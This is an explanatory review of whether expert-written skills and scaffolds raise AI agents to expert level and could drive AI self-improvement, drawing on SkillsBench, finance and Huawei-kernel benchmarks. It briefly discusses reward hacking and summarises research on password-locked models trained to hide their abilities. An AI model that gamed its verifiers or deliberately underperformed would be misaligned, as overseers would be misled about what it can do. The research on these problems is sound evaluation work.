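# Human-curated knowledge and AI self-improvement: the elicitation argument and its evidence

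## The argument in five steps

The elicitation argument is an account of how AI could reach expert level in technical work and then keep improving. It starts from the observation that AI systems can often do more than they show when someone simply types in a request. On this view, a small amount of well-chosen expert knowledge, in a form the system can use, may be enough to raise its work to a specialist's level or above. In the stronger form of the argument, AI systems will learn to prepare such knowledge themselves and apply it to AI research, and each round of improvement will help bring about the next.

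The systems discussed here are language models, programs that take in and produce text using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in training. A long and expensive first run, called pre-training, fits the model to a vast body of text, and shorter fine-tuning runs then fit it to chosen examples. The numbers stay fixed in use, so whatever a user puts into a request, whether a sentence or a whole manual, affects only that piece of work. Expert knowledge can therefore reach a model through further training, which changes the model permanently, or through the request, which must include the knowledge each time. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call what a model absorbs in training "passive" knowledge and what it obtains while working "active" knowledge. They note that passive knowledge is often weak in specialised or fast-changing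 fields, where experts would seem to have most to add.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, reasons about it, takes an action such as running a command, and receives the result as its next observation. The model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, runs the commands, returns the results and keeps a record of the work. A verifier is a check that scores an attempt without human judgement, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, a timer or a proof checker. A knowledge package is expert knowledge in a form that a model can use, such as an instruction file, worked examples, a small programming language or a training set. One common kind is the skill, a short instruction file, often with scripts and reference material, that an agent loads when a task calls for it.

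### The steps

No single writer has made the whole argument. The five steps are a reconstruction from several writers, some of whom hold only part of it.

1. Language models hold abilities that default use does not show.
2. The missing piece is often small, and human experts can write it down.
3. With that piece, a verifier and many attempts, a system matches the experts and then passes them.
4. AI systems learn to write and improve the packages themselves.
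5. When AI systems do this for AI research, the gains compound.

Step 1 was in circulation by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. That month Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, remarked that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do. In this general form the claim is very hard to refute, because there might always be a better instruction that nobody has found. It can be tested only by measuring the difference that support makes to a particular model on a particular set of tasks.

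Step 2 claims that the missing knowledge is small and that experts can supply it. It would fail if that knowledge consisted of thousands of small facts instead of a few rules, or if the experts couldn't put it into words. It is more likely to hold when a model has the general skill but lacks the local details. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, gives the example of code for less common AI chips. Models write fairly good code for Nvidia's widely used chips, but they have seen few public examples for rarer ones, and there a specially designed scaffold helps. Zhou and colleagues see precision as the strength of expert-written skills, since an expert can spell out exceptions and safety rules. The weakness of these skills is that people write and maintain them slowly.

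Step 3 rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the verifier never errs. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, 200 attempts give about a 98% chance of success, but when p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. On this account, the expert's contribution is to raise p above zero, and the model then succeeds through repeated attempts, 200 of which would be too many for a human expert to make in an afternoon.

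This explains how a system could match the experts better than it explains how one could surpass them. To surpass them, the system must at least occasionally produce something better than what the experts knew how to write down, and the verifier must rank it higher. A timer can do that because a faster program gets a better time, but a pass/fail test cannot distinguish an excellent solution from an adequate one. The choice of field therefore matters a great deal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concedes that writing kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on an AI chip, suits AI systems unusually well because success is so easy to check. Reward hacking is also a danger. A system may raise the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and more attempts give it more chances to find a loophole.

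Step 4 removes the human author. Zhou and colleagues describe expert-written skills as a seed layer for more automated methods, in which agents extract reusable procedures from records of their past runs, from documents, or from the demands of the task. Researchers are already building such systems. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), for example, compares several methods for generating and revising skills on a common set of 87 tasks. Others have so far only conjectured that this would work. When models did badly on a test of realistic chip design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, Clark wrote that he had a feeling a current AI system could perhaps build itself a scaffold that would radically improve the result, but he did not offer an experiment.

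Step 5 applies the claim about many technical fields to AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as systems capable of "fully building their own successors", and Clark estimates at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. But the gains compound only if an improvement speeds up later improvement as well as raising current performance.

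Steps 1 to 3 could all be true even if step 4 were false. Human experts would then raise AI performance once in each field and have to find something new to write. Step 4 also has a weakness that carries over from step 3. A system that revises its own instructions by trial needs some score to judge whether a revision helped, and it has none where no verifier exists.

### The elicitation gap

Step 1 centres on the elicitation gap, which is a model's score on a set of tasks with the best known support minus its score on the same tasks in default use.

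In an invented example, a model receives 100 programming tasks with only a description of each, and solves 30. With a two-page file of advice from an expert, it solves 48. With the file, a compiler to test its code, and ten attempts at each task, it solves 65. The elicitation gap is 65 − 30 = 35 percentage points.

This gap can change. If someone writes a better file next month and the model then solves 72 tasks, the gap widens to 42 points although the model has not changed. A newer model might solve 60 tasks by default and 75 with support, which is a gap of only 15 points even though the model is better in both conditions. One likely cause of this narrowing is that the developer has trained the useful advice into the new model, so a shrinking gap does not indicate that progress has slowed.

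The total also doesn't show how much each addition contributed. In the example, the expert's file added 18 points, and the compiler and repeated attempts together added 17. An experimenter who added everything at once could report the 35 points but not how many came from the expert. That is awkward for step 2, which is a claim about the expert's contribution alone.

### Drawing out an ability and supplying information

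Support can raise a model's score by bringing out an ability the model already had or by giving it information it lacked. Both widen the measured gap, but only the first is "elicitation" in the ordinary sense.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt. Pasting in a French-English dictionary is not, because it supplies the translations.

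The same researchers also tested models that were known to have a hidden ability. They trained the models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not, then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one easily recognisable group of problems also unlocked good performance on others. This is roughly what we should expect when fine-tuning draws out an existing ability, because very little data produced improvement well beyond the problems it covered. However, a password lock is artificial, and a model that underperforms for ordinary reasons may not improve as readily.

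One of their findings bears directly on step 3. Fine-tuning became less reliable without good demonstrations, and they point out that good demonstrations may be lacking when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating. Experts cannot demonstrate a higher level of skill than they have. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could still recognise a good answer, simple reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) recovered most of the ability, provided the demonstrations were not too poor. This suggests that for a system to surpass its teachers, being able to check its answers probably matters more than the teachers' examples.

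Nobody knows in advance which of the two effects an ordinary knowledge package has, but an experimenter can find out. One way is to remove the package's specific facts, leaving general advice such as "test the code before submitting it", and measure how much of the improvement remains. Another is to quiz the model on those facts without the package. If it already answers correctly, the package was a reminder. A third is to have the model write its own package before it starts, then compare its scores with no package, with its own, and with the expert's. If its own works as well as the expert's, the model already had the knowledge. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, describes a benchmark called SkillsBench that makes this three-way comparison. The cleanest test of whether a package supplies knowledge uses facts the model cannot have met in training, such as the commands of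 an invented programming language, so that any improvement from them comes from knowledge the model did not already have.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, drew the line in a slightly different place. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) told evaluators to sort a model's failures by how easily someone could repair them. "Spurious" failures include refusals, formatting errors, and the lack of a few facts that would help on every task, such as the current date or how the tools work. Evaluators should repair these and count the repaired result. A lack of facts or hints specific to one task is a "real" failure, which evaluators should leave unrepaired in the final test. METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses that experiments had not confirmed. By METR's standard, much of what experts put into knowledge packages repairs real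 failures, and so supplies something the model lacked.

The difference matters most for step 4. If a package draws out knowledge the model already holds, the model could plausibly write the package itself. If the package supplies new knowledge, an unaided system must get that knowledge by reading documentation, running experiments or asking a person, each of which takes time and may fail.

### What "beats experts" can mean

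Step 3 ends with the system passing the experts, and researchers support such claims with at least three quite different human standards.

The mildest comparison is with a standard tool or library. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write kernels for Huawei chips, and reports that 46.2% of these kernels matched or beat the speed of PyTorch, a library widely used by AI researchers, in its ordinary "eager" mode. Skilled people wrote PyTorch, so the comparison is fair up to a point. But they wrote it to work acceptably in many situations, so a program that only has to do one thing on one chip has an advantage.

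A harder standard is to outperform one expert with limited time. Anthropic tests its models by having them make a small language-model training program run as fast as possible. Clark reports that a human researcher should need four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. That is far more than a researcher would achieve in a working day, but the benchmark does not show how far the researcher would get in a month.

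The most demanding standard is the best human result on record, which may reflect years of work by many people building on each other's results. PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents fine-tune small open models, comes close to this standard because its human baseline is the fine-tuned versions released by the models' own developers. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, about half the 51% scored by the human-tuned versions, although on another task agents outperform what a researcher can do in an afternoon.

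Differences in resources complicate all three comparisons. A system that makes thousands of attempts may cost far more or far less than the expert's salary for the day. In its evaluation protocol, METR (2024) rated tasks by the hours a person would need, and advised giving the model a computing budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour. That rule is generous to the model, but it makes the terms of the comparison explicit.

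### Earlier versions of the idea

AI researchers were trying to capture expertise in a form that machines could use long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that reasoned from stored rules to diagnose infections or configure complicated equipment. "Knowledge engineers" had to get the rules by interviewing specialists and then turn them into code. In 1977 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the approach, identified this work as the field's bottleneck. It was slow and costly, and some of the best experts could not explain what they did. Chess was a notorious example. Strong programs relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves because programmers could not turn the masters' judgement into rules.

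On his page *Knowledge Acquisition*, Tom Gruber, who worked on the problem at the time, blames the bottleneck for the failure of expert systems to spread. He recalls that businesses chose relational databases, which stored facts in plain tables and were far easier to build and maintain. In a 1989 book, he proposed that machines should learn from experts directly. The program would watch a specialist work through a case and ask for the reasons behind each decision. In one experiment, it interviewed a cardiac surgeon about the treatment of a patient with signs of heart disease.

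Step 2 in effect claims that language models have eased the bottleneck. An expert system had only its rules, so its developers had to write down everything, including what any beginner would take for granted. A language model already has the beginner's knowledge and much of what is in the textbook, and it can process ordinary prose, so the expert only has to write down the rest. The old questions of how much that is and whether the expert can express it remain, but on a smaller scale.

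The modern form of the argument emerged from work on forecasting and safety. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among candidate answers, and better fine-tuning data. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

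The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single one of these estimates. A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing, because extra training tends to help across tasks, while an enhancement often helps on only one kind of task. For example, fine-tuning a model on human examples of following instructions improved its instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the computing would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. The researchers also left out the cost of human labour, which had held back expert systems.

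METR treated the same matter as a practical problem for safety testing, where a score that is too low could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Its protocol's test was whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the model's result. In a companion study, METR (2024) measured some of these gains directly on 195 tasks, from simple programming to hard science questions. With the same basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained version of GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's fine-tuned release of June 2023 solved about 30%. METR's own additions, which included better tools and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step, raised the figure to 38%, but this rise was not statistically significant. The team had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the measured gain from fine-tuning may be too large. It also warned that it had left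 many techniques untried.

Later measurements have also shown that a general-purpose scaffold can add little. METR (2026) measured how long a task the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither agent seemed to do better than METR's default scaffolds, one of which does little more than let the model act, look at the result and act again. Once a developer has trained a model to work as an agent, most of what a scaffold can still add may have to come from knowledge of the particular job.

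## Expert-written skills across many kinds of task

Skills offer the widest test of step 2 so far, because researchers have given agents the same tasks with and without skills in fields from finance to hydrology. Agents usually do better with skills, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the expert's knowledge.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains the skill's name, a one-line description and then instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also include scripts for the agent to run, templates, worked examples or reference documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the later version of *SkillsBench*, counted about two million public skills and downloaded some 767,000. About 60% of those downloaded contained only the SKILL.md file. The median instruction file was roughly 1,200 tokens (the word fragments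 in which models read text), or about two pages.

At the start of a job, Claude Code and Codex read only the names and descriptions of the skills in a particular folder. They open the full file when a description seems to fit the task. Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent, requires the model to call a separate activation command. An agent may therefore fail to open an excellent skill if its description is vague.

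*SoK* defines a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls the skill. In a SKILL.md file, the one-line description serves as C. The definition separates skills from tools, which perform a single operation and involve no decisions, and from plans, which an agent draws up for one job and then discards.

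### One task with and without its skills

SkillsBench includes a task about flooding at river gauges. The agent has to decide what counts as a flood, using US Geological Survey (USGS) measurements. A flow that is ordinary in a large river would flood a creek, so each station needs its own threshold.

In the later version of the benchmark, 18 combinations of model and scaffold attempted this task three times each. Without skills they passed once in 54 runs, typically because the agents chose a simple cut-off or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. With skills they passed 37 times. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a skill that specified the standard USGS method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution. A hydrologist using it takes the largest flow in each year of a station's record, converts these figures to logarithms, and calculates their mean m, their standard deviation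 s and their skewness (how lopsided they are). The flow Q that the river exceeds about once every T years then follows from

log Q = m + K × s

where K depends on T and on the skewness. The skill also contained the exact function calls for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

A language model has almost certainly seen this method in training, since hydrology textbooks cover it. On this account the skill was mostly a reminder, which is elicitation in the strict sense. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists three skills for the task: instructions for downloading water levels from the USGS, the exact web address of the National Weather Service's flood thresholds, and code for counting the flood days. An agent can't work out a web address by reasoning. Li and colleagues' own review of the runs also lists this task among those where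 naming the right data source helped, so the agents probably received both a reminder and some new information.

### Results on SkillsBench

The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields, chosen from 322 that 105 contributors had submitted. Each task has its own data, a reference solution and a verifier made of ordinary software tests. An agent passes only if every test succeeds, and no person or language model grades the work. The task description never mentions the skills. Contributors had to write skills for a whole class of problems, and an automatic audit searched for leaked answers, such as file names or constants from the test task.

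The agents worked with no skills, with curated skills written by people and checked by the organisers, or with self-generated skills. The later version repeats the comparison with newer models.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and fields | 84 tasks, 11 fields | 87 tasks, 8 fields |
| Combinations of model and scaffold | 7 | 18 |
| Average pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
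| Average pass rate with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain from curated skills | +16.2 points | +16.6 points |
| Effect of self-generated skills | −1.3 points on average (5 combinations) | −8.1 to −11.5 points (3 combinations) |
| Gain from curated skills on those same combinations | +13.9 to +23.3 points | +18.2 to +24.8 points |
| Tasks on which curated skills lowered the pass rate | 16 | 13 |

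The gain from curated skills was about the same in both versions, although the models scored about ten points higher without help in the later one. Every combination in both versions gained from the skills. In the later version, the gain ranged from 4.1 points for a small Google model to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

The gains vary widely by field. In the first version, they were 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare. Li and colleagues suggest that models need more help with clinical data work because they have seen much less of it in training than software. That is plausible, but the first version includes only two healthcare tasks. The later version has no separate healthcare category, and its gains range from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science, with software at 11.6. Its largest gain on a single task was in software, where the pass rate on a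 task about caching language-model requests rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The field may matter less than whether the task depends on one procedure that models get wrong by default.

Skills can also hurt performance. In the first version, the largest drop in pass rate was 39.3 points, on a task about merging classification trees. In the later version it was 7.4 points, or four runs in 54, so a few of the 13 negative results there may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues examined the runs, they found that agents had followed a skill and used a more elaborate method than the task needed, or had abandoned an approach that they handled better on their own. Some ended up with software that they couldn't debug.

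Tasks with fewer or shorter skills gained more. Tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points in the first version and 19.0 in the later one, while tasks with four or more gained 5.9 and 10.1. Tasks with the most exhaustive documentation lost 2.9 points in the first version and gained 0.7 in the later one. This pattern would support step 2 by suggesting that a small piece of knowledge is enough, but the researchers compared different tasks and never gave agents the same task with a short skill and then a long one. The group with the longest documentation in the later version has only five tasks, and difficult tasks may attract longer documentation.

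A small model with skills can outperform a larger one without them, but the larger model leads again when it has skills too. In the first version, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 passed 27.7% of the time with skills, against 22.0% for the much larger Opus 4.5 without them. Opus 4.5 reached 45.3% with skills, so the gap between the two models grew from 11 points to nearly 18. Similarly, in the later version, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills and GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them, but GLM 5.1 scored 58.4% with skills.

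The gain of about 16 points depends partly on how the organisers chose tasks and skills. They rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and their checklist for contributors required tasks to be significantly easier with skills. They also picked unusually good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the organisers' own scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. An office that installed a random assortment of public skills should therefore expect a smaller gain.

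### Skills in realistic settings

Liu and colleagues tried to find out how much less. They argue that the SkillsBench skills fit their tasks too closely, sometimes amounting to a step-by-step solution, and that the benchmark spares the agent the work of finding them. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively harder conditions. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

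| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which it could load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with other skills from the collection | 43.5% |
| A search over the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1% |
| A search over the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The advantage shrank from 20 points to 3. In the hardest condition, the two other models tested scored slightly below their baselines, with Kimi K2.5 at 19.8% against 21.8% and Qwen3.5 at 19.7% against 20.5%.

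Most of the fall happens while the curated skills are still available, because the agent fails to pick them out, not because the skills fit the tasks poorly. When the skills were already in its folder, Claude loaded the complete set in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when the folder also held other skills. The best search method returned about two thirds of the right skills among its first five results. Better descriptions and better search could recover some of this loss.

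The 38.4% result is more serious for step 2, because it suggests that a large library of general skills is a poor replacement for one written with this kind of task in mind. It does not prove that the curated skills were unfairly close to the tests, since a public collection may have nothing useful on flood statistics even if the flood skill was written honestly. Li and colleagues' later version gives better evidence of a close fit. It lists features of the skills behind the ten largest gains, including the exact file format that the verifier inspects and the mathematical property that it checks. An outside specialist would know the right method but could not guess the file format, so part of the gain comes from knowing how the tasks are graded. Workplaces also have their own formats and conventions, and it is reasonable to count them as knowledge that a newcomer lacks. But somebody has to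 write them down for each kind of job, which is the labour that held back expert systems.

### Instructions or scripts

A skill can hold programs as well as advice, and a program may do the hard part of the task for the model. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tests 12 kinds of investment work, including choosing a portfolio, estimating its losses in a market shock and extracting figures from company accounts. Its verifiers award scores between 0 and 1. Across eight models, curated skills raised the mean score from 0.366 to 0.528. This gain of 16.2 points on a 100-point scale happens to equal the first SkillsBench figure.

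In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, the same researchers (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) then gave agents either the skills' written documents or their programs, but not both, on identical tasks.

| What the agent had | Mean score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.366 | |
| Documents only | 0.422 | +5.6 points |
| Programs only | 0.561 | +19.5 points |
| The full skill | 0.528 | +16.2 points |

The programs alone did better than the programs and documents together. If the gains from each had added up, the full skill would have gained 25.1 points, 8.9 more than it did. Bek and colleagues attribute this shortfall largely to the limit of 12 turns per task, since an agent that uses turns to find and read documents has fewer left for calculation. The comparison is imperfect because agents with only the programs could call them directly, while agents with the full skill had to run them through an extra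 command.

The skill's scripts matter so much because they save the model from having to copy numbers. To choose a portfolio of 30 shares, an optimiser needs a table of 900 numbers that describes how the prices move together. A model that copies this table into a command tends to alter the last few digits, which changes the best portfolio. The scripts instead pass the numbers from the task file straight to the optimiser. This expertise is useful, but it fixes a clerical weakness in the model without improving its understanding of finance.

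Documents mattered on some tasks. When agents had to name the risks in a portfolio, documents alone raised the score from 0.023 to 0.382, while programs alone raised it only to 0.029. But the verifier accepted only four labels, and the document listed them word for word. In a second scaffold, the share of answers using other labels fell from 85% to 34% when the agent had the document. After the researchers later corrected this and two other scoring quirks, the gain from the full skill on this task fell from 37.6 points to 7.9 across the six models that ran reliably. The gain over all 12 kinds of task fell only from 21.8 points to 19.2.

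The finance skills also fit their tests by design, since the benchmark's developers wrote them for it. Still, the study changes what step 2 can establish. The experts supplied compact material that helped a great deal, and most of it was working software. A model that runs an expert's optimiser is using an ability the expert supplied rather than revealing one it already had.

### Where the environment already gives feedback

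An agent may learn much of what a skill contains from a verifier or a well-made tool. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue this in *When Skills Don't Help*, based on a reanalysis of 180 runs in which one agent attempted 15 computer-security exercises with four different amounts of written guidance. The agent passed 77.8% of the time with the least guidance and 86.7% with the most, a difference of 8.9 points (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6). A test across all four conditions gave p = 0.71, so differences this large would be common even if guidance had no effect.

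Chacko and colleagues propose that skills help least where tools return quick, precise and consistent responses, because the agent can then correct itself. The idea is sensible, but their data cannot confirm it. The 16.2 points from the first SkillsBench fall well within their interval, and their agent started at 77.8%, which left little room for improvement. They acknowledge both problems. The experiment also did not vary the quality of the feedback. The small gain for software in the first SkillsBench would fit the hypothesis, since programmers' tools report errors promptly, but it fits Li and colleagues' explanation about training data equally well. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tasks with good and poor feedback, each with and without skills.

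A weaker form of step 2 still holds after these objections. Short packages written by people who know the work raise pass rates, by a wide margin on some tasks. But the packages have to cover the right kind of task, the agent has to open them, and much of their value may come from code and local conventions. The evidence does not support the idea that a page or two of general advice would bring out an agent's ability across a whole field.

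### Skills that models write for themselves

Step 4 requires models to write useful packages without the expert. The first SkillsBench found no evidence that they can. Agents that wrote their own skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents with none, and only Opus 4.6 improved, by 1.4 points. Some of the agents' skills were too vague to use, such as one that recommended a well-known data library without explaining how to apply it. On specialised tasks, the agents often failed to notice that they needed special knowledge.

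The experiment compared skills drawn from experience with the agent's first guesses, which is a strong reason not to read much into this result. The prompt told the agent to write between one and five skills before attempting the task, and then to use them, so it had not yet made any mistakes to learn from. The people who wrote the curated skills drew on earlier work in their fields.

In the later version, one session of the agent wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The first session had Anthropic's skill-creator, a human-made skill for writing good skills. The results were worse than before, with losses of 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

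Li and colleagues closely examined a small number of these runs, and much of what they found had little to do with the quality of the advice. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving session never opened the skills. In a Claude Code run, where both sessions shared one trial, the writing session produced a correct answer to the task but saved it only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve anything. It also used up the run before the solving session could submit anything. A few runs were missing, which could account for at most three points of the loss. The score is therefore weaker evidence of what the models know than its size suggests.

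Other failures were about content. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of a 3D-printed part. The agent's own skill gave the scan's units as millimetres and included a script with a thousandfold conversion, and both solving runs submitted an answer that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against that assumption. The organisers later changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was partly at fault. The clearest success was also suspect. On a task about a web page that shifts as it loads, the agent's skill listed the faulty components and every identifier that the verifier checks, so it would be no use on another page.

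The results in finance are milder. In the main experiment, self-generated skills added 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and doubled the median number of tokens from about 20,000 to 40,000. The agents had to write, reload and apply their skills within the same 12 turns. In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues stopped cutting off long documents, and self-generated skills added 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.4. Human-written documents still did 6.6 points better. This comparison is fairer than the main one because neither side had programs. But it leaves a gap in the evidence, because programs provided most of the benefit in finance and agents in the self-generated condition could not write any, although writing programs is what current models do best.

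Liu and colleagues had the agent read the task, search the public collection, attempt a solution and judge the attempt without access to the verifier. The agent then rewrote the skills it had found. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, but Kimi K2.5's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude's pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%, so the extra attempt was not enough by itself. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind, Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it had found and 65.5% with skills it had rewritten. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting multiplies the quality of existing skills and creates little new knowledge.

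On this evidence, models are poor at writing skills in one attempt from what they already know, even with an expert's guide to skill-writing. They are better at adapting material that people have written. These findings do not settle step 4, in which a system would test its packages, keep the good ones and repair the rest. Bek and colleagues note that their benchmark does not test this process, and other researchers have since let agents improve their skills over many rounds. None of these experiments tested for the compounding that step 5 needs.

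### No expert sat the test

All these figures compare agents with other agents. A rise from 34% to 50% shows that skills help, but not whether the agent is now close to a specialist, far behind or ahead. SkillsBench contributors estimated how long a typical specialist would need without AI. They put 53 of the 87 tasks in the later version at one to four hours, and 28 at longer. But nobody timed specialists on the tasks or ran their work through the verifier.

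The closest thing to a human score is the reference solution, which must pass every test before the organisers accept a task. The best combination in the later version, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands scaffold, passed 67.3% of the time with skills, so it failed about a third of its attempts at tasks known to be solvable. But each attempt cost $1.67 on average, far less than paying a specialist for an afternoon. A specialist who had not seen the tests might also fail some of them by using the wrong file format. Testing whether skills produce expert-level work would require giving specialists and agents the same instructions and a stated budget.

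They would also have to test whole jobs. Bek and colleagues linked nine investment tasks into one process, from reading a client's rules to rebalancing the portfolio, and gave the curated skills to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Every portfolio obeyed the client's rules when each stage received correct inputs, but none of the 33 did when the agent had to work from its own earlier results. The agent had miscopied the rules at the first stage, and it found no problems later because it checked the portfolio against the miscopied version. The study covered only one model and one client, but the agent had scored almost perfectly on most of the stages when they were tested separately.

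## Writing code for Huawei chips, where public examples are scarce

Engineers have already written fast programs for most common operations on AI chips, so researchers can time a model's program against a human standard, which SkillsBench lacks. Huawei's Ascend chips are a useful test of step 2 because language models program well in general but have seen very little code for this hardware.

### What a kernel does

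A neural network runs as a long series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or rescaling a row so that its average is zero. Each operation needs a program called a kernel, which fetches the numbers from the chip's main memory, computes the result and writes it back. A library such as PyTorch includes many kernels and calls them as the network runs. If a kernel is badly written, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data and runs below its advertised speed.

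A faster kernel helps more when its operation takes up more of the network's running time. If an operation takes a fraction f of the time and a new kernel makes it s times faster, the network's running time falls by a fraction f × (1 − 1/s). In *AgenticCANN*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that spent about 11% of its time on normalisation, which rescales values. Their system wrote a normalisation kernel up to 6.65 times faster than PyTorch's, which saves up to 0.11 × (1 − 1/6.65), or about 9%, of the running time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 11%, so making the whole network much faster takes many good kernels.

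Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CANN Bench* that new model designs and number formats now create demand for new kernels faster than engineers can write them by hand.

### Why Ascend chips are hard for language models

Programmers write Ascend kernels in AscendC, a language based on C++, and have to manage the chip's memory themselves. The chip computes only on data in a small on-chip memory, so the kernel must cut a large table into tiles that fit. It copies in a tile, computes, and copies out the result. A fast kernel overlaps these stages, fetching the next tile while it works on the current one. A separate program on the computer's ordinary processor, the host, chooses the tile sizes, and the two programs have to agree on them.

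Copies must also move whole blocks of 32 bytes. A row of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each fills 62.5 blocks, so the kernel needs extra code for the leftover half. Qiu and colleagues found that breaking this rule caused about 40% of the failures in first attempts. Gao and colleagues test for a related weakness. At least half of each operation's public test cases have row lengths that don't fit the chip's preferred transfer size, and many of these lengths are prime.

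A good programmer could learn all this from enough examples, but few are public. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) gives a model an operation written in PyTorch and one example of the output format. The model must write a kernel and the code that calls it, and the benchmark checks the results against the original. According to *AscendCraft*, even the best models were correct less than 5% of the time on Ascend. *AscendOptimizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models of 2025 solved 44% to 53% of the tasks on Nvidia chips and 0.7% to 2.1% on Ascend.

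*AscendKernelGen* (Cao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 4,000 failed model-written kernels by type of error. In 51.9% of them, a call to an AscendC function didn't match any real version of that function, for instance because the arguments were in the wrong order. Faulty syntax, structure and preprocessing together accounted for only 3.7%. This suggests that the models could write C++ but lacked knowledge specific to AscendC.

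### A small language between the model and the chip

*AscendCraft*, from Nanjing University and Huawei, had the model write in an easier language first. This small language was designed for Ascend kernels in the style of Triton, a popular language for programming graphics chips. It hides the alignment rules and the long lists of copying options, but the programmer still decides how to divide the work among the chip's cores, how large to make the tiles, and when to copy and compute.

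The model receives a description of this language and a few complete programs written by experts, then writes a program for the new operation. The experts wrote separate examples for each class of operation, because a kernel that adds up rows needs a different plan from one that changes each number independently.

Next, the model translates its program into AscendC in up to four passes. The first produces the host program. The second reserves on-chip memory and sets up the queues that pass data between stages. The third turns each block of copying or computing code into its own AscendC function. An optional fourth adds padding where the data don't fill whole blocks. For each pass, the researchers supply translation rules, the relevant function definitions and an example. A compiler checks the code after every pass, and the model must fix any errors before going on.

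The researchers illustrate the language with softmax, an operation that turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For a row x whose largest value is m, the result is

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m)

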